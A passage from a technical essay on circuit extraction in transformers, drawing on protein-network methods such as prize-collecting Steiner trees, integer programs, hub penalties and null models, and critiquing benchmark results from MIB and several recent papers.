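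- $\sum_{a_{uv}>0}x_{uv}\ge\rho k$. This optional constraint reserves a share $\rho$ of the budget for edges with positive scores.

In the example graph from the earlier sections, keeping B→T requires B to have an incoming edge. The only one is A→B, which in turn requires S→A. The solver must therefore keep the whole chain or none of it.

If the graph has no loops, these constraints together guarantee that every kept edge lies on a route from input to output, even though no single constraint requires this. Suppose an edge from $u$ to $v$ is kept. If $u$ is not the input, it has a kept incoming edge from another used node, so we can step back to that node and repeat. This walk must end, because the number of nodes is finite and, without loops, we can never visit the same node twice. It can only end at the input, which is the only node that needs no incoming edge. By the same argument, a forward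 walk from $v$ must end at the output. The two walks and the edge between them form a complete route.

The proof fails in an interactome because interactomes contain loops. For example, MEK1 activates ERK, and ERK acts back on MEK1. If a solver keeps both edges, each protein has one incoming and one outgoing edge, so the pair satisfies every constraint even if nothing connects it to a receptor. Suppose we add such a pair to the example graph, with a score of 0.9 on each edge and no other connections. With a budget of four edges, the solver would choose S→H→T plus the isolated loop, which scores 3.0, over the best connected answer, which scores 2.0. An undirected interaction causes the same problem if the solver represents it as two opposite edges. Biologists therefore need stronger constraints that apply to whole groups of nodes, such as those in the exact Steiner solvers.

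### Why stranded edges have no effect

In the standard faithfulness test, where excluded edges carry corrupted values, Hanna and colleagues write the input to node $v$ as

$$\sum_{u}\left[x_{uv}\,z_u+(1-x_{uv})\,\tilde z_u\right]$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ during the test and $\tilde z_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt.

Every node with no kept route from the input produces its corrupted output. This follows by induction over these nodes in the order the model computes them. The first has no kept incoming edges, so it produces its corrupted output. Any kept edge into a later one must come from another such node, since otherwise there would be a kept route from the input. If all the earlier ones produce their corrupted outputs, then $z_u=\tilde z_u$ on these edges, and the sum is the same whether or not the circuit keeps them. So the later node also produces its corrupted output.

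An edge leaving such a node carries the same value whether or not it is in the circuit, so deleting it cannot change the result. Deleting a node with no route to the output cannot change the result either.

Under this test, a valid circuit must therefore be connected. An edge that can't affect the result shouldn't count as part of the mechanism, and a circuit with many such edges is smaller than its edge count suggests. Biologists, by contrast, have to assume that the proteins they detected belong to one connected process. The proof justifies only deleting edges that can't affect the result, not adding weak edges to connect a circuit.

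It also helps to explain why greedy selection does better than taking the top-scoring edges. Removing stranded edges doesn't make either method's circuit less faithful, but when both methods select the same number of edges, the one that selects more stranded edges has fewer useful ones.

A connected circuit may still not work properly. The usual count of 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small includes three edges from each earlier node into every attention head, one each for the query, key and value inputs. The query and key inputs determine where the head attends, and the value input determines what it copies. A circuit that keeps only a value edge into a head satisfies the connectivity constraints, but the head copies information using the attention pattern from the corrupted prompt.

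The proof depends on filling excluded edges with values from a single corrupted run. Some researchers instead use *mean ablation*, which fills them with each component's average output over a data set. A stranded component then receives average inputs, but its output for those inputs generally differs from its average output. Suppose a component squares its input, which is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half. Its average output is 1, but it outputs 0 for the average input of 0. If the circuit keeps the component's outgoing edge, that edge therefore passes on 0 instead of 1. This value is the same for every prompt, so the edge carries no information about the input, but keeping it can still change the measured faithfulness. Researchers who use mean ablation should therefore clean up the circuit before they test it.

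Error nodes in an attribution graph cause a different problem because their values come from the clean prompt. A feature that receives signal only from error nodes can change the output even though no path connects it to a token. The proof therefore holds only if error nodes count as inputs. If only tokens count, the clean-up removes features that affect the behaviour.

### The example graph at each size

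With a budget of four edges, the greedy algorithm adds B→T, H→T, S→H and C→T, in that order. This leaves B and C with no incoming edges, so the clean-up deletes them and only S→H→T remains. The integer program keeps the routes through H and C, which together use the full budget of four edges.

The table compares the two methods at each budget from two to seven edges, naming each route by its middle nodes. The last two columns give the share of the full effect on T that each method recovers, with greedy selection first.

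| Edges allowed | Greedy, after clean-up | Integer program | Recovered if scores are one-step effects | Recovered if A→B should be 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | H | 0%, 60% | 0%, 32% |
| 3 | H | A–B | 60%, 13% | 32%, 47% |
| 4 | H | H and C | 60%, 87% | 32%, 53% |
| 5 | H and C | A–B and H | 87%, 73% | 53%, 79% |
| 6 | H and C | A–B and H | 87%, 73% | 53%, 79% |
| 7 | All three | All three | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

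In the fourth column, each score is the effect of one node on the next, as in an attribution graph, so a route's effect is the product of its scores. This makes the route through A and B weak. By this measure, the integer program does worse than greedy selection at three, five and six edges, although its total score is higher.

In the last column, the scores are edge attribution scores, which estimate each edge's effect on the output. Exact patching would give all three edges of the A–B chain the same score, because replacing any of them sends the same corrupted value into T. The 0.1 between two scores of 0.9 must therefore be an error. If the correct value is 0.9 and the routes' effects are additive, the integer program does better at every budget below seven. In a real transformer, nodes have many other inputs and outputs, so unequal scores along a chain may be correct.

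The circuits from the integer program are also not nested, whereas greedy circuits only grow as the budget increases. The program selects the A–B chain at three edges, drops it at four and selects it again at five. An edge in the smallest circuit is therefore not necessarily the most important one, and the researcher has to solve the problem again for each size.

### How MIB scores circuits

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes four tasks for testing circuits: naming the person who receives an object, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

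$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two competing answers, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the circuit with no edges. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the model. Values above 1 are possible if the circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer.

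Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two separate goals: finding the parts that help a model with a task, and reproducing everything it does, including its mistakes. MIB therefore has two metrics. Each combines results from circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

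Here $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges. A higher *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is better, and the best *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is 0.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises a method for correctly finding components that work against the answer. Such components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. The penalty is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the model, since a circuit with too many of them behaves differently, but less reasonable if the aim is to list every important component.

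Both metrics also give little weight to small circuits. Half of the integral covers circuits with more than 50% of the edges, and less than 1% covers circuits with under 1% of the edges. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.015. That is better than the 0.03 that integrated gradients achieve in GPT-2 on the task of naming the recipient. Yet circuits with under 1% of the edges are the easiest to study, and a stranded edge wastes the largest share of their edge budget.

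For a more direct check, Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer to contain a known circuit. They measured how often each method ranked an edge in the circuit above one outside it, so chance is 0.5. The best method, a form of integrated gradients, scored 0.81. Directly patching each edge scored only 0.28.

### Testing the integer program

Nikankin and colleagues tested their program on six model-task pairs, drawn from three of MIB's models and three of its tasks. They left out the largest model because the solver slows down sharply as the number of edges grows. All the edge scores came from EAP-IG.

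They combined the integer program with two other changes. One is the reserved share of positive edges, which they used for CMD. The other is *bootstrapping*, which they used for CPR to remove edges whose scores change sign. Besides the 9.1% of edges with unstable signs in GPT-2, they found 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. To filter these out, they drew ten random resamples of the training data, scored every edge on each and calculated a confidence interval:

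$$\mu_e\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's ten scores. They kept an edge only if its whole interval lay beyond a threshold on the positive or the negative side.

The standard deviation across resamples is already the usual bootstrap estimate of a score's uncertainty, so dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about three times too narrow for the intended 95% confidence. The filter therefore keeps some edges whose sign is still uncertain.

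On the test data, the combined methods beat greedy selection in four of the six cases on each metric:

| Task and model | CMD, greedy | CMD, integer program with positive share | CPR, greedy | CPR, integer program with bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient, GPT-2 | 0.0308 | **0.0294** | 2.49 | **2.51** |
| Naming the recipient, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0374 | **0.0370** | 2.27 | **2.51** |
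| Naming the recipient, Gemma-2 | **0.0658** | 0.0760 | **5.62** | 5.45 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1846 | **0.1820** | 1.06 | **1.09** |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | **0.0880** | 0.0907 | 1.88 | **1.91** |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.0458 | **0.0451** | **1.91** | 1.89 |

Most of these differences are small. The largest improvement in CMD is 0.0026, and the largest deterioration is 0.0102. In two of the six cases, the method with the better CMD on the validation data had the worse CMD on the test data.

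On the validation data, the integer program without the other changes beat greedy selection in three of six cases on CMD and in two of six on CPR. Bootstrapping with greedy selection raised CPR in all six cases. Adding the integer program raised CPR further in three cases and lowered it in the other three, so bootstrapping probably accounts for most of the gain in CPR.

The effect of the reserved share is less clear. Reserving 90% of the budget for positive edges gave the same CMD as reserving nothing, which suggests that the solver already met the 90% minimum without being required to. A looser minimum should then have no effect either, but reserving 30% changed the CMD in five of the six cases. The code may therefore implement a different rule from the published one.

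Overall, the integer program's higher total scores did not bring clearly higher faithfulness, and Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better attribution scores could help.

Better edge scores may not be enough, because adding them up counts a route's effect once for every edge in the route. Suppose the budget is ten edges and all scores are exact. A single ten-edge route with an effect of 0.5 has a total score of 5. Five separate two-edge routes, each with an effect of 0.4, have a combined score of 4, but they recover 2.0 if their effects add up. The solver would choose the long route and recover 0.5, a quarter as much.

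Both methods returned connected circuits, so testing the value of connection itself would require comparing an optimal connected circuit with an optimal unconstrained one, using the same scores and number of edges. This comparison would be easy to run because the optimal unconstrained circuit consists of the top-scoring edges.

*Isolating Path Effects*, a method that Brunello and colleagues entered in the same competition, provides some indirect evidence. It scores complete paths from input to output, so its circuits are connected from the start. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, its CMD for naming the recipient in GPT-2 was 0.02, among the best results. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of random edges, so connection does not make up for a poor choice of paths. The integer program's entry, which combined all three changes, had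 a similar failure. It matched the best methods on most tasks, but its CMD on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary integrated gradients.

### Connected circuits in larger models

In their study of benchmark errors, Tan and colleagues enforce connection only on the output side. Each node in their graphs is the model's internal state at one layer and token position. For each pair of layers, they keep the largest edges that together account for 85% of the total absolute relevance (their attribution score). They then delete every node with no route to the final prediction.

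Deleting nodes with no route to T can still leave nodes that have lost all their incoming edges. In the example graph, the four highest-scoring edges are S→A, B→T, S→H and H→T. The deletion removes A but keeps B, which has no incoming edges. A second search, forward from the input, would also remove B. Without it, a diagram can include steps that seem to start partway through the model.

Requiring complete routes can make a circuit much larger. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) studied refusal and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They searched for edges that reproduce the model's internal signal for each trait, measured along a fixed direction in its activations. For sycophancy, they used one direction derived from prompts and another from responses.

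| Signal | Type of circuit | Edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Connected | 699 | 99% |
| Sycophancy, from prompts | Top-scoring edges | 3,000 | 103% |
| Sycophancy, from prompts | Connected | 3,403 | 82% |
| Sycophancy, from prompts | Connected | 16,451 | 101% |
| Sycophancy, from responses | Top-scoring edges | 3,000 | 98% |
| Sycophancy, from responses | Connected | 7,326 | 72% |
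| Sycophancy, from responses | Connected | 14,656 | 77% |

For the sycophancy signal from prompts, the connected circuit needed more than five times as many edges to match the top-scoring edges. For the signal from responses, none of the connected circuits tested came close to matching them.

The top-scoring edges did not form complete routes from the input, so they should have recovered little under the standard test. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu say their test uses clean activations on the selected edges. If these are stored from the clean run, an edge next to the target can deliver the right value even when nothing in the circuit computes it. The 103% would then show that these edges carry the signal, but not that the circuit can produce it from the prompt. Testing that requires recomputing every value inside the circuit from the input onwards.

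## Checking for bias toward hubs and well-studied parts

A *hub* is a node with far more edges than most others. Methods that search for connected subgraphs tend to select hubs whether or not they matter to the process under study, because hubs offer short routes between many pairs of nodes. In an interactome, some proteins are hubs partly because biologists have studied them so much. To measure these effects, researchers can compare their result with what the method returns on a *null model*, a randomised network or data set in which there is nothing to find.

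### Why hubs attract connection-seeking methods

Suppose every edge carries the same penalty. A tree that joins $k$ terminals needs at least $k-1$ edges, and a hub that interacts with all of them can join them with $k$, only one more than the minimum. The hub therefore gives a low-penalty tree even when the terminals are chosen at random.

A hub is also likely to be connected to many terminals by chance. If $k$ terminals are chosen at random in a network of $n$ proteins, a protein with $d$ partners will be connected to $kd/(n-1)$ of them on average. One of the human networks studied in *CommWalker* (Luecken, Page and colleagues, 2017) has 15,405 proteins with an average of about 21 partners each. With 100 random terminals in that network, an average protein would be connected to 0.14 terminals, while a protein with 1,500 partners would be connected to about ten.

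Requiring proteins to be connected rules out little, because adding a handful of other proteins is often enough to connect an arbitrary list. *On the limits of active module identification* (Lazareva, Baumbach and colleagues, 2021) points out that current protein networks have a very small diameter, so even the most distant proteins are only a few steps apart.

### Why well-studied proteins become hubs

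An interaction normally enters a database because someone looked for it, and biologists study some proteins much more than others. Tuncbag and colleagues note that essential, highly conserved and abundant proteins get extra attention. A protein with many recorded interactions may therefore really have many partners, or biologists may just have searched harder for them.

The same research attention also distorts the evaluation of results. Biologists often judge a group of proteins by whether its members share functional labels, and well-studied proteins have more labels as well as more recorded interactions. Luecken and colleagues measured the effect in two human networks by taking 10,000 short random walks from every protein and treating the proteins on each walk as a mock module. Mock modules scored higher on all four common measures of shared function in regions where more of the proteins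 had labels.

Their remedy, CommWalker, compares a module with its own surroundings. It starts random walks from the module's members and stops each walk when it has visited as many proteins as the module contains. If $m$ of $M$ walks score higher than the module, its value is

$$T=\frac{m+1}{M+1}$$

and a low $T$ means that the module stands out from its neighbourhood. The modules that passed ordinary scoring but failed this test tended to be small, well studied and in well-studied regions.

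### Rewiring the network

Researchers can test how much a method depends on each node's degree (its number of edges) by running it on a network with the same degrees but different connections. *Degree-preserving rewiring* produces such a network by repeatedly picking two edges, $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$, and replacing them with $a$–$d$ and $c$–$b$, unless this would join a protein to itself or duplicate an existing edge. After many swaps, each protein has as many partners as before, but most of them are different.

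Lazareva and colleagues used random networks of this kind to test popular methods for finding *disease modules*, groups of interacting proteins that could underlie a disease. These methods combine a protein network with molecular measurements, most often of gene activity. For every method except DOMINO, the modules found in the real networks were no more biologically meaningful than those found in random networks with the same degrees. Lazareva and colleagues conclude that most of the methods learn mainly from node degrees and make little use of information about which proteins interact.

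Kersting, Bucheron and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring and evaluating network medicine-based disease modules with nextflow*, ran a similar test and got a more favourable result. They started from genes that a database associates with a disease, called seeds, and compared six tools that add further proteins to them:

- DOMINO looks for dense parts of the network that contain more seeds than expected.
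- ROBUST connects the seeds with Steiner trees.
- A bias-aware version of ROBUST does the same but penalises well-studied proteins.
- DIAMOnD repeatedly adds the protein with the most significant number of links to the current module.
- Random walk with restart spreads outward from all the seeds until they are connected.
- The first-neighbours method adds every direct partner of a seed.

The team used five diseases and ten networks, for 50 combinations. To measure how much rewiring changed a module, they calculated the overlap between the original and new modules, which is the number of proteins in both divided by the number in either. The median overlap was below 0.3. When they kept the network and removed a single seed, the median overlap was above 0.9 for most tools. They conclude that none of the tools relies on degrees alone.

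Kersting and colleagues tested whether rewiring the network changes which proteins a tool selects, while Lazareva and colleagues tested whether it makes the selection less biologically meaningful. A tool could select almost entirely different proteins after rewiring and still get the same score for biological meaning, particularly if both selections are full of well-studied proteins. Low overlap between the selections is therefore weaker evidence in a tool's favour than a drop in that score.

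The overlap also includes the seeds, which most of the tools keep in every run. Suppose a module contains 100 seeds and 100 added proteins. If rewiring replaces every added protein, the two modules still share 100 of their 300 distinct proteins, an overlap of 0.33. Comparing only the added proteins would be more informative.

Kersting and colleagues compared modules across diseases with and without the seed genes. With the seeds included, the modules from DOMINO and both versions of ROBUST grouped by disease, as they should. Without the seeds, only DOMINO's modules still mostly did so, but modules for the same disease from different networks had overlaps below 0.25, and DOMINO did not separate Crohn's disease from ulcerative colitis well. For the other tools, the apparent specificity came mainly from the seeds. This result agrees better with Lazareva and colleagues' findings than the rewiring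 result does.

Dependence on degree increased significantly with the number of edges in the network for ROBUST, random walk with restart and first neighbours. More complete data are therefore not always better for these methods, because the additional edges may include more false ones and create more shortcuts through hubs.

### Shuffling the data

A researcher can also keep the network and shuffle the experimental scores among the genes, which tests whether the result depends on the experiment. *DOMINO* (Levi, Elkon and Shamir, 2021) did this with six earlier methods, using ten data sets on gene activity and ten on genetic variants associated with diseases and other traits. It recorded which labels from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions, were unusually common in the modules. Real and shuffled scores often gave the same labels, so those labels were little evidence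 about the condition under study.

The team turned this into a permutation test. The test shuffles the scores, reruns the method and records each label's strongest enrichment in any module, typically repeating these steps 5,000 times. A label passes only if its enrichment in the real data is in the top 5% of these values. On gene-activity data, an average of 5% of the labels passed for one version of jActiveModules, a widely used method, and 72% for NetBox, the best of the six.

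The test can take several days on a 44-core server. Levi and colleagues therefore designed DOMINO, a separate and much faster algorithm that does no permutations of its own. It works in four steps:

1. It divides the network into dense, non-overlapping regions.
2. It keeps the regions with more active genes than expected, using a lenient threshold.
3. It solves a prize-collecting Steiner tree problem inside each region and splits larger results that don't contain enough active genes.
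4. It reports the pieces that pass a strict test for an excess of active genes.

The Steiner step never leaves a region, so a hub cannot join active genes from distant parts of the network. This probably helps explain why DOMINO depends little on degree. When Levi and colleagues applied the permutation test to DOMINO's output, 89% of its labels passed on gene-activity data and 84% on genetic data. They designed both the algorithm and the test, but Lazareva and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different null model.

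DOMINO also had drawbacks in the comparison by Kersting and colleagues. It typically kept fewer than half of the seeds, and removing one seed changed its modules more than it changed the other tools' modules.

Levi and colleagues also looked for the source of the uninformative labels. They searched the network for modules without using any experimental data, and 37% of the 6,573 labels were enriched in at least one module. These labels were common in every method's results, but they failed the permutation test no more often than other labels. Excluding every label that the network tends to produce would therefore discard real findings and miss many false ones. An interpretability researcher who excludes every component that appears in the circuits for several tasks could make the same mistakes.

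### Penalising hubs and well-studied proteins

Omics Integrator, the Steiner forest software from the earlier section, can charge for hubs directly. It replaces the prize of each node $v$ with

$$p'(v)=\beta\,p(v)-\mu\cdot\text{degree}(v)$$

so a protein without evidence of its own has a negative prize, and the algorithm includes it only if it saves enough elsewhere. The default value of $\mu$ is 0, which turns the penalty off.

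In the example graph, suppose that H has 40 edges in all, 38 of which lead to proteins outside the diagram. With $\beta=1$, the best undirected tree goes through H, has A and B as leaves, and costs 1.0. The chain S–A–B–T costs 1.1. Both trees contain S, A, B and T, so the penalties on these nodes cancel out, and only the penalty on H matters. The chain becomes the better answer when

$$1.0+40\mu>1.1$$

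that is, when $\mu$ is above 0.0025. If the solver respects edge directions, it selects the chain even without a penalty.

Tuncbag and colleagues tested the penalty on proteins from three unrelated pathways, which control RNA splicing, the breakdown of a sugar product and cell movement. Without the penalty, the software joined all the proteins into one tree. With $\mu=0.009$, it correctly separated them into three trees.

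The right value of $\mu$ is hard to choose. At $\mu=0.009$, a protein with 500 interactions has a penalty of 4.5, more than the cost of four completely unreliable edges. But some proteins with hundreds of partners, such as ERK, are central to real pathways. Tuncbag and colleagues used a much lower value, 0.002, for a network built from brain-tumour cell data, and advise trying several settings. The effect of $\mu$ depends on the prizes and the number of edges in the network, so a value that worked in one study may fail in another.

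According to *Performance Assessment of the Network Reconstruction Approaches on Various Interactomes*, Omics Integrator 2 moves the penalty from nodes to edges and bases it on the degrees of the two proteins that an edge connects. A hub that joins many terminals is therefore penalized for every edge used instead of only once, so the penalty is heaviest for star-shaped answers.

The original ROBUST, described in *Robust disease module mining via enumeration of diverse prize-collecting Steiner trees* (Bernett, Krupke and colleagues, 2022), keeps the proteins that recur across many different trees. A newer version, bias-aware ROBUST, is designed to reduce study bias by penalizing overstudied proteins. Kersting and colleagues found that the newer version depended less on node degrees than the original, and that it also took much longer detours, including proteins up to six edges from the nearest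 seed.

Kersting and colleagues also removed each seed in turn and checked whether the tool added it back. Relative to module size, bias-aware ROBUST and first neighbours did worst, and the original ROBUST did better. However, known disease genes tend to be well studied, so this test favours tools that select well-studied proteins. Bias-aware ROBUST's lower score may reflect a real loss of accuracy, the removal of an unfair advantage, or both.

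### What counts as a hub in a transformer

A transformer's wiring has no study bias. Its architecture determines every edge, and a researcher can score them all. But the number of edges at a node also says almost nothing about what the node does. In GPT-2 small, with the usual total of 32,491 edges, a head in layer $l$ (counting from 0) has

$$3(1+13l)+(409-37l)=412+2l$$

edges, where the first term counts incoming edges and the second counts outgoing ones. All 144 heads therefore have between 412 and 434. The MLPs range from 421 edges in the first layer to 157 in the last, purely because of their position. A penalty based on degree would be nearly the same for every head and would favour late MLPs for no good reason.

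Rewiring also fails, because every connection that the order of computation allows already exists and any permitted swap would duplicate an edge. Researchers can rewire a graph only if some of its edges have already been removed, as in a pruned attribution graph.

Hubs in a transformer are better defined by the strength of their connections. Suppose a feature G in a scaled attribution graph receives half its input from one token and supplies a fifth of the input of most later features. The path from the token through G to any of those features has a strength of 0.1. If a later feature has hundreds of inputs, its direct edge from the token is probably weaker. When an edge of strength $s$ has a cost of $-\log s$, the lowest-cost path from the token to nearly every terminal then goes through G, as it would through a hub in an interactome.

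This may describe the model accurately, but if G responds to something that nearly all prompts share, such as the start of a sentence, it explains little about the particular behaviour. Edge attribution scores partly avoid this problem, because a component that produces the same output on the clean and corrupted prompts scores zero. The weights in an attribution graph come from a single prompt, so they lack this correction, and hub bias is more likely to distort a search that uses them.

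Ordinary circuits also seem to contain general-purpose components. In the study by Li and Subramani, the circuits for two tasks shared many heads and MLPs, similar to the added proteins that were not specific to any disease. This overlap does not show whether the shared components have unusually strong connections or whether both tasks need them.

Labels can reintroduce study bias. Features that are easy to label have an advantage if a researcher gives prizes to features with relevant labels or judges a circuit by how sensible its labels look. CommWalker's approach could help. The researcher would compare the circuit's labels with those of random groups of features from the same part of the graph.

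### Hub features in Geneformer

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked for hubs in Geneformer, a transformer trained on single-cell measurements of gene activity. The hubs were sought among features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Kendiukhov switched off 4,065 features in layer 5, one at a time, and measured the effect on features in layers 6, 11 and 17 across 20 cells. Kendiukhov counted an effect as an edge if it was large compared with its variation and had a consistent direction.

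This gave 1,393,850 edges. The median number of edges per feature was 284 and the mean was 343, but 72 features (1.8%) had more than 1,000. The largest hub had 2,138 edges and a label related to suppressing gene activity. Kendiukhov suggests that such hubs are bottlenecks through which information must flow.

The published counts support a weaker conclusion. Together with the individual figures for the top 20 hubs, they imply that only about 6% to 7% of all edges start from the 72 features, though that is still more than their share of the features. The edges also measure total effects, including those that pass through the layers in between, so a feature with many edges may have few direct connections and act mainly through one or two strong intermediates. It may also have many edges just because it is active in more cells, since switching off an inactive feature changes nothing.

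Of the top 20 hubs, 8 had no biological label. Kendiukhov presents this as evidence of bias in earlier work that traced only labelled features. However, 46.2% of all features had no label, so a random sample of 20 would include about 9 unlabelled features on average. Hubs are therefore no less likely to have labels than other features. Even so, a search restricted to labelled features would have missed those 8 hubs.

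Kendiukhov also reports that tracing every feature found 27 times as many edges as an earlier study of 30 labelled features, but the settings differed:

| | Earlier study | Full study |
|---|---|---|
| Features switched off | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Total edges | 52,116 | 1,393,850 |
| Edges per feature | 1,737 | 343 |
| Edges per feature and layer | 145 | 114 |

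The total rose because the full study traced 135 times as many features. It found fewer edges per feature, mostly because it measured fewer layers. Even the last row is only a rough comparison, because the number of cells also differed.

Geneformer processes genes rather than words, so we can't infer from its hubs how common hubs are in a language model. To check directly, one could compute attribution graphs for many unrelated prompts and record each feature's influence in each graph. A feature with a large influence in nearly all of them would be a hub for the purposes of circuit extraction.

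### Null models for circuits

Randomisation can also show how strong the evidence is for each selected node. Omics Integrator can shuffle the prizes among the terminals, or assign them to random proteins with a similar distribution of degrees. Tuncbag and colleagues suggest that Steiner nodes that rarely appear in these random runs are more likely to be specific to the problem. Patil and colleagues tested each gene in their flow network by randomising the sources and targets, and found that genes carrying more flow tended to be more significant. According to *AMEND*, the module-finding tool NetCore uses 100 rewired networks to assign a p-value to every protein.

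Interpretability researchers could use similar checks. Each one keeps some properties of the original and randomises the rest.

| Null model | What stays the same | What it tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewired graph | The number of edges at each node | Whether the particular connections matter | Tried on protein networks by Lazareva and colleagues and Kersting and colleagues; proposed for circuits |
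| Shuffled scores or prizes | The graph and the set of values | Whether the result depends on the evidence | Tried on protein networks by Levi and colleagues; proposed for circuits |
| Random circuit of equal size | The number of edges | Whether a good result needs these edges | Tried on language models by Mueller and colleagues |
| Untrained model | The architecture and the method | Whether the pattern comes from training | Proposed for circuits |

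When a researcher rewires a pruned attribution graph, every new edge must still run forward through the model. Each target should also keep its set of incoming weights, with only their sources changed, so that the shares entering it still add up to 1. The researcher then repeats the search on the rewired graph and runs the real model with the nodes the search selects. If these nodes reproduce the behaviour as well as the original selection did, the particular connections contributed little to the choice. This test would answer for transformers the question that Lazareva and colleagues asked about proteins, judging the result by faithfulness instead of by labels that favour well-studied parts.

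Shuffling edge scores works even on a complete component graph. A full shuffle may be too weak a baseline because it also removes any tendency for scores to be higher in certain layers. Shuffling only among edges that join the same pair of layers keeps that tendency. If a circuit does no better than circuits found after this restricted shuffle, it shows which layers matter but not which components within them. For a Steiner search, the researcher can instead move the prizes to random nodes in the same layers and check whether the same Steiner nodes appear.

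Random circuits are the simplest null model. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, they did far worse than the best methods. But a small random set of edges may fail simply because it contains no complete route from input to output. A stricter test would draw complete routes at random until they use as many edges as the circuit. These routes should be about as long as the circuit's own, because a route picked uniformly from GPT-2 small passes through about 17 heads and MLPs on average, and a few routes of that length would use as many edges as a small circuit has.

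If an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights also shows a few hubs and many weakly connected features, that pattern need not reflect anything the trained model has learned. To run this test on Geneformer, the researcher would have to train new autoencoders on the untrained model and repeat the tracing with the same thresholds. Faithfulness is a poor measure here because its denominator is the difference between the full model's performance and an empty circuit's, which is usually close to zero in an untrained model.

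The number of random runs limits how small a p-value any of these tests can give. With CommWalker's formula, the smallest possible p-value from 100 runs is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A researcher who tests all 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small and wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive needs a p-value of at most 0.05/156 for each component, which takes at least 3,119 runs. This is probably practical if each run only repeats the search on a small graph. If each run also measures faithfulness, the researcher may have to test fewer components or accept a higher chance of false positives.

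## Handling unstable and equally good answers

A selection method can return different subgraphs for the same behaviour for three reasons. The researcher may have changed a setting, such as the weight on prizes. The input data may have changed, as when a new sample of prompts gives new attribution scores. Or several subgraphs may score equally well, and the solver picks one arbitrarily. To find the cause, a researcher can vary one thing at a time. Sweeping the settings tests the first explanation, drawing new prompts tests the second, and listing the same nodes in a different order reveals ties.

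### Sensitivity to settings

In the directed example graph, the best tree depends on β, the weight on the prizes of omitted nodes:

| β | Best tree | Objective | After removing dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | S→H→T | 0.8 + β | S→H→T |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | S→H→T, with A attached to S | 0.9 + 0.5β | S→H→T |
| Above 0.4 | S→A→B→T | 1.1 | S→A→B→T |

Only the change at 0.4 affects what the circuit does, because A is a dead end until then. The researcher can't choose β by minimizing the objective, which is lowest at β = 0 because omitting nodes then carries no penalty.

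Magnano and Gitter faced this problem on a much larger scale. They started with 1,257 human genes that eight gene-silencing screens had linked to influenza infection, and ran the prize-collecting Steiner forest with 1,000 combinations of settings. They then ranked the settings and merged the networks within each of three groups: the top, middle and bottom 50. The merged network had 86 nodes for the top group, 7,337 for the middle and 15 for the bottom. The default settings gave a network of 6,676 nodes.

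The protein NXT2 illustrates the difference. It was not among the 1,257 genes, but a later screen identified it as a possible contributor to infection. In the network of 86, it belongs to a separate group of 12 proteins, which is a specific prediction. The default network also contains NXT2, but attaches it only to a hub, with 727 proteins within three steps. Because that network selects 6,676 proteins, its inclusion of NXT2 is hardly a prediction.

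Magnano and Gitter rank settings by how closely the resulting network resembles pathways that experts have curated. They count how often each possible arrangement of two, three or four nodes occurs in a network. There are 17 such arrangements, called *graphlets*, including those with no edges. If $F_i(G)$ is the frequency of graphlet $i$ in network $G$, the distance between two networks is

$$D(G,H)=\sum_{i=1}^{17}|F_i(G)-F_i(H)|$$

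A network's score is its average distance to the closest fifth of the pathways in Reactome, a curated database, and the setting with the lowest score is chosen.

In the test of the ranking, a network counted as implausible if it had fewer than 10 or more than 1,000 nodes, depended too much on one hub, or had other features that are unusual in biology. The ranking separated plausible from implausible networks better than the alternatives in 30 of 36 comparisons. It was also slightly better at recovering known pathways, but the overlap with those pathways was so low that a few interactions accounted for the differences.

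This approach risks circularity because it favours networks that look like known pathways, and the criteria for judging it come partly from the same literature. About 77% of the Reactome pathways used as references meet those criteria. Magnano and Gitter acknowledge the connection and add that their method would overlook a good pathway with an unusual shape.

The method may depend less on curated detail than this suggests. Randomly replacing edges in the reference pathways hardly changed its ability to spot implausible networks. It may therefore work mainly as a filter for size and density, which would make it useful for rejecting absurd networks but not for choosing between two reasonable ones.

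Interpretability researchers have no comparable library of curated circuits. The few well-studied circuits reflect the methods used to find them, so imitating their shape would copy those methods' biases. But researchers can measure faithfulness directly at each setting, then choose the smallest circuit that reaches a faithfulness target set in advance.

### Sensitivity to prompts

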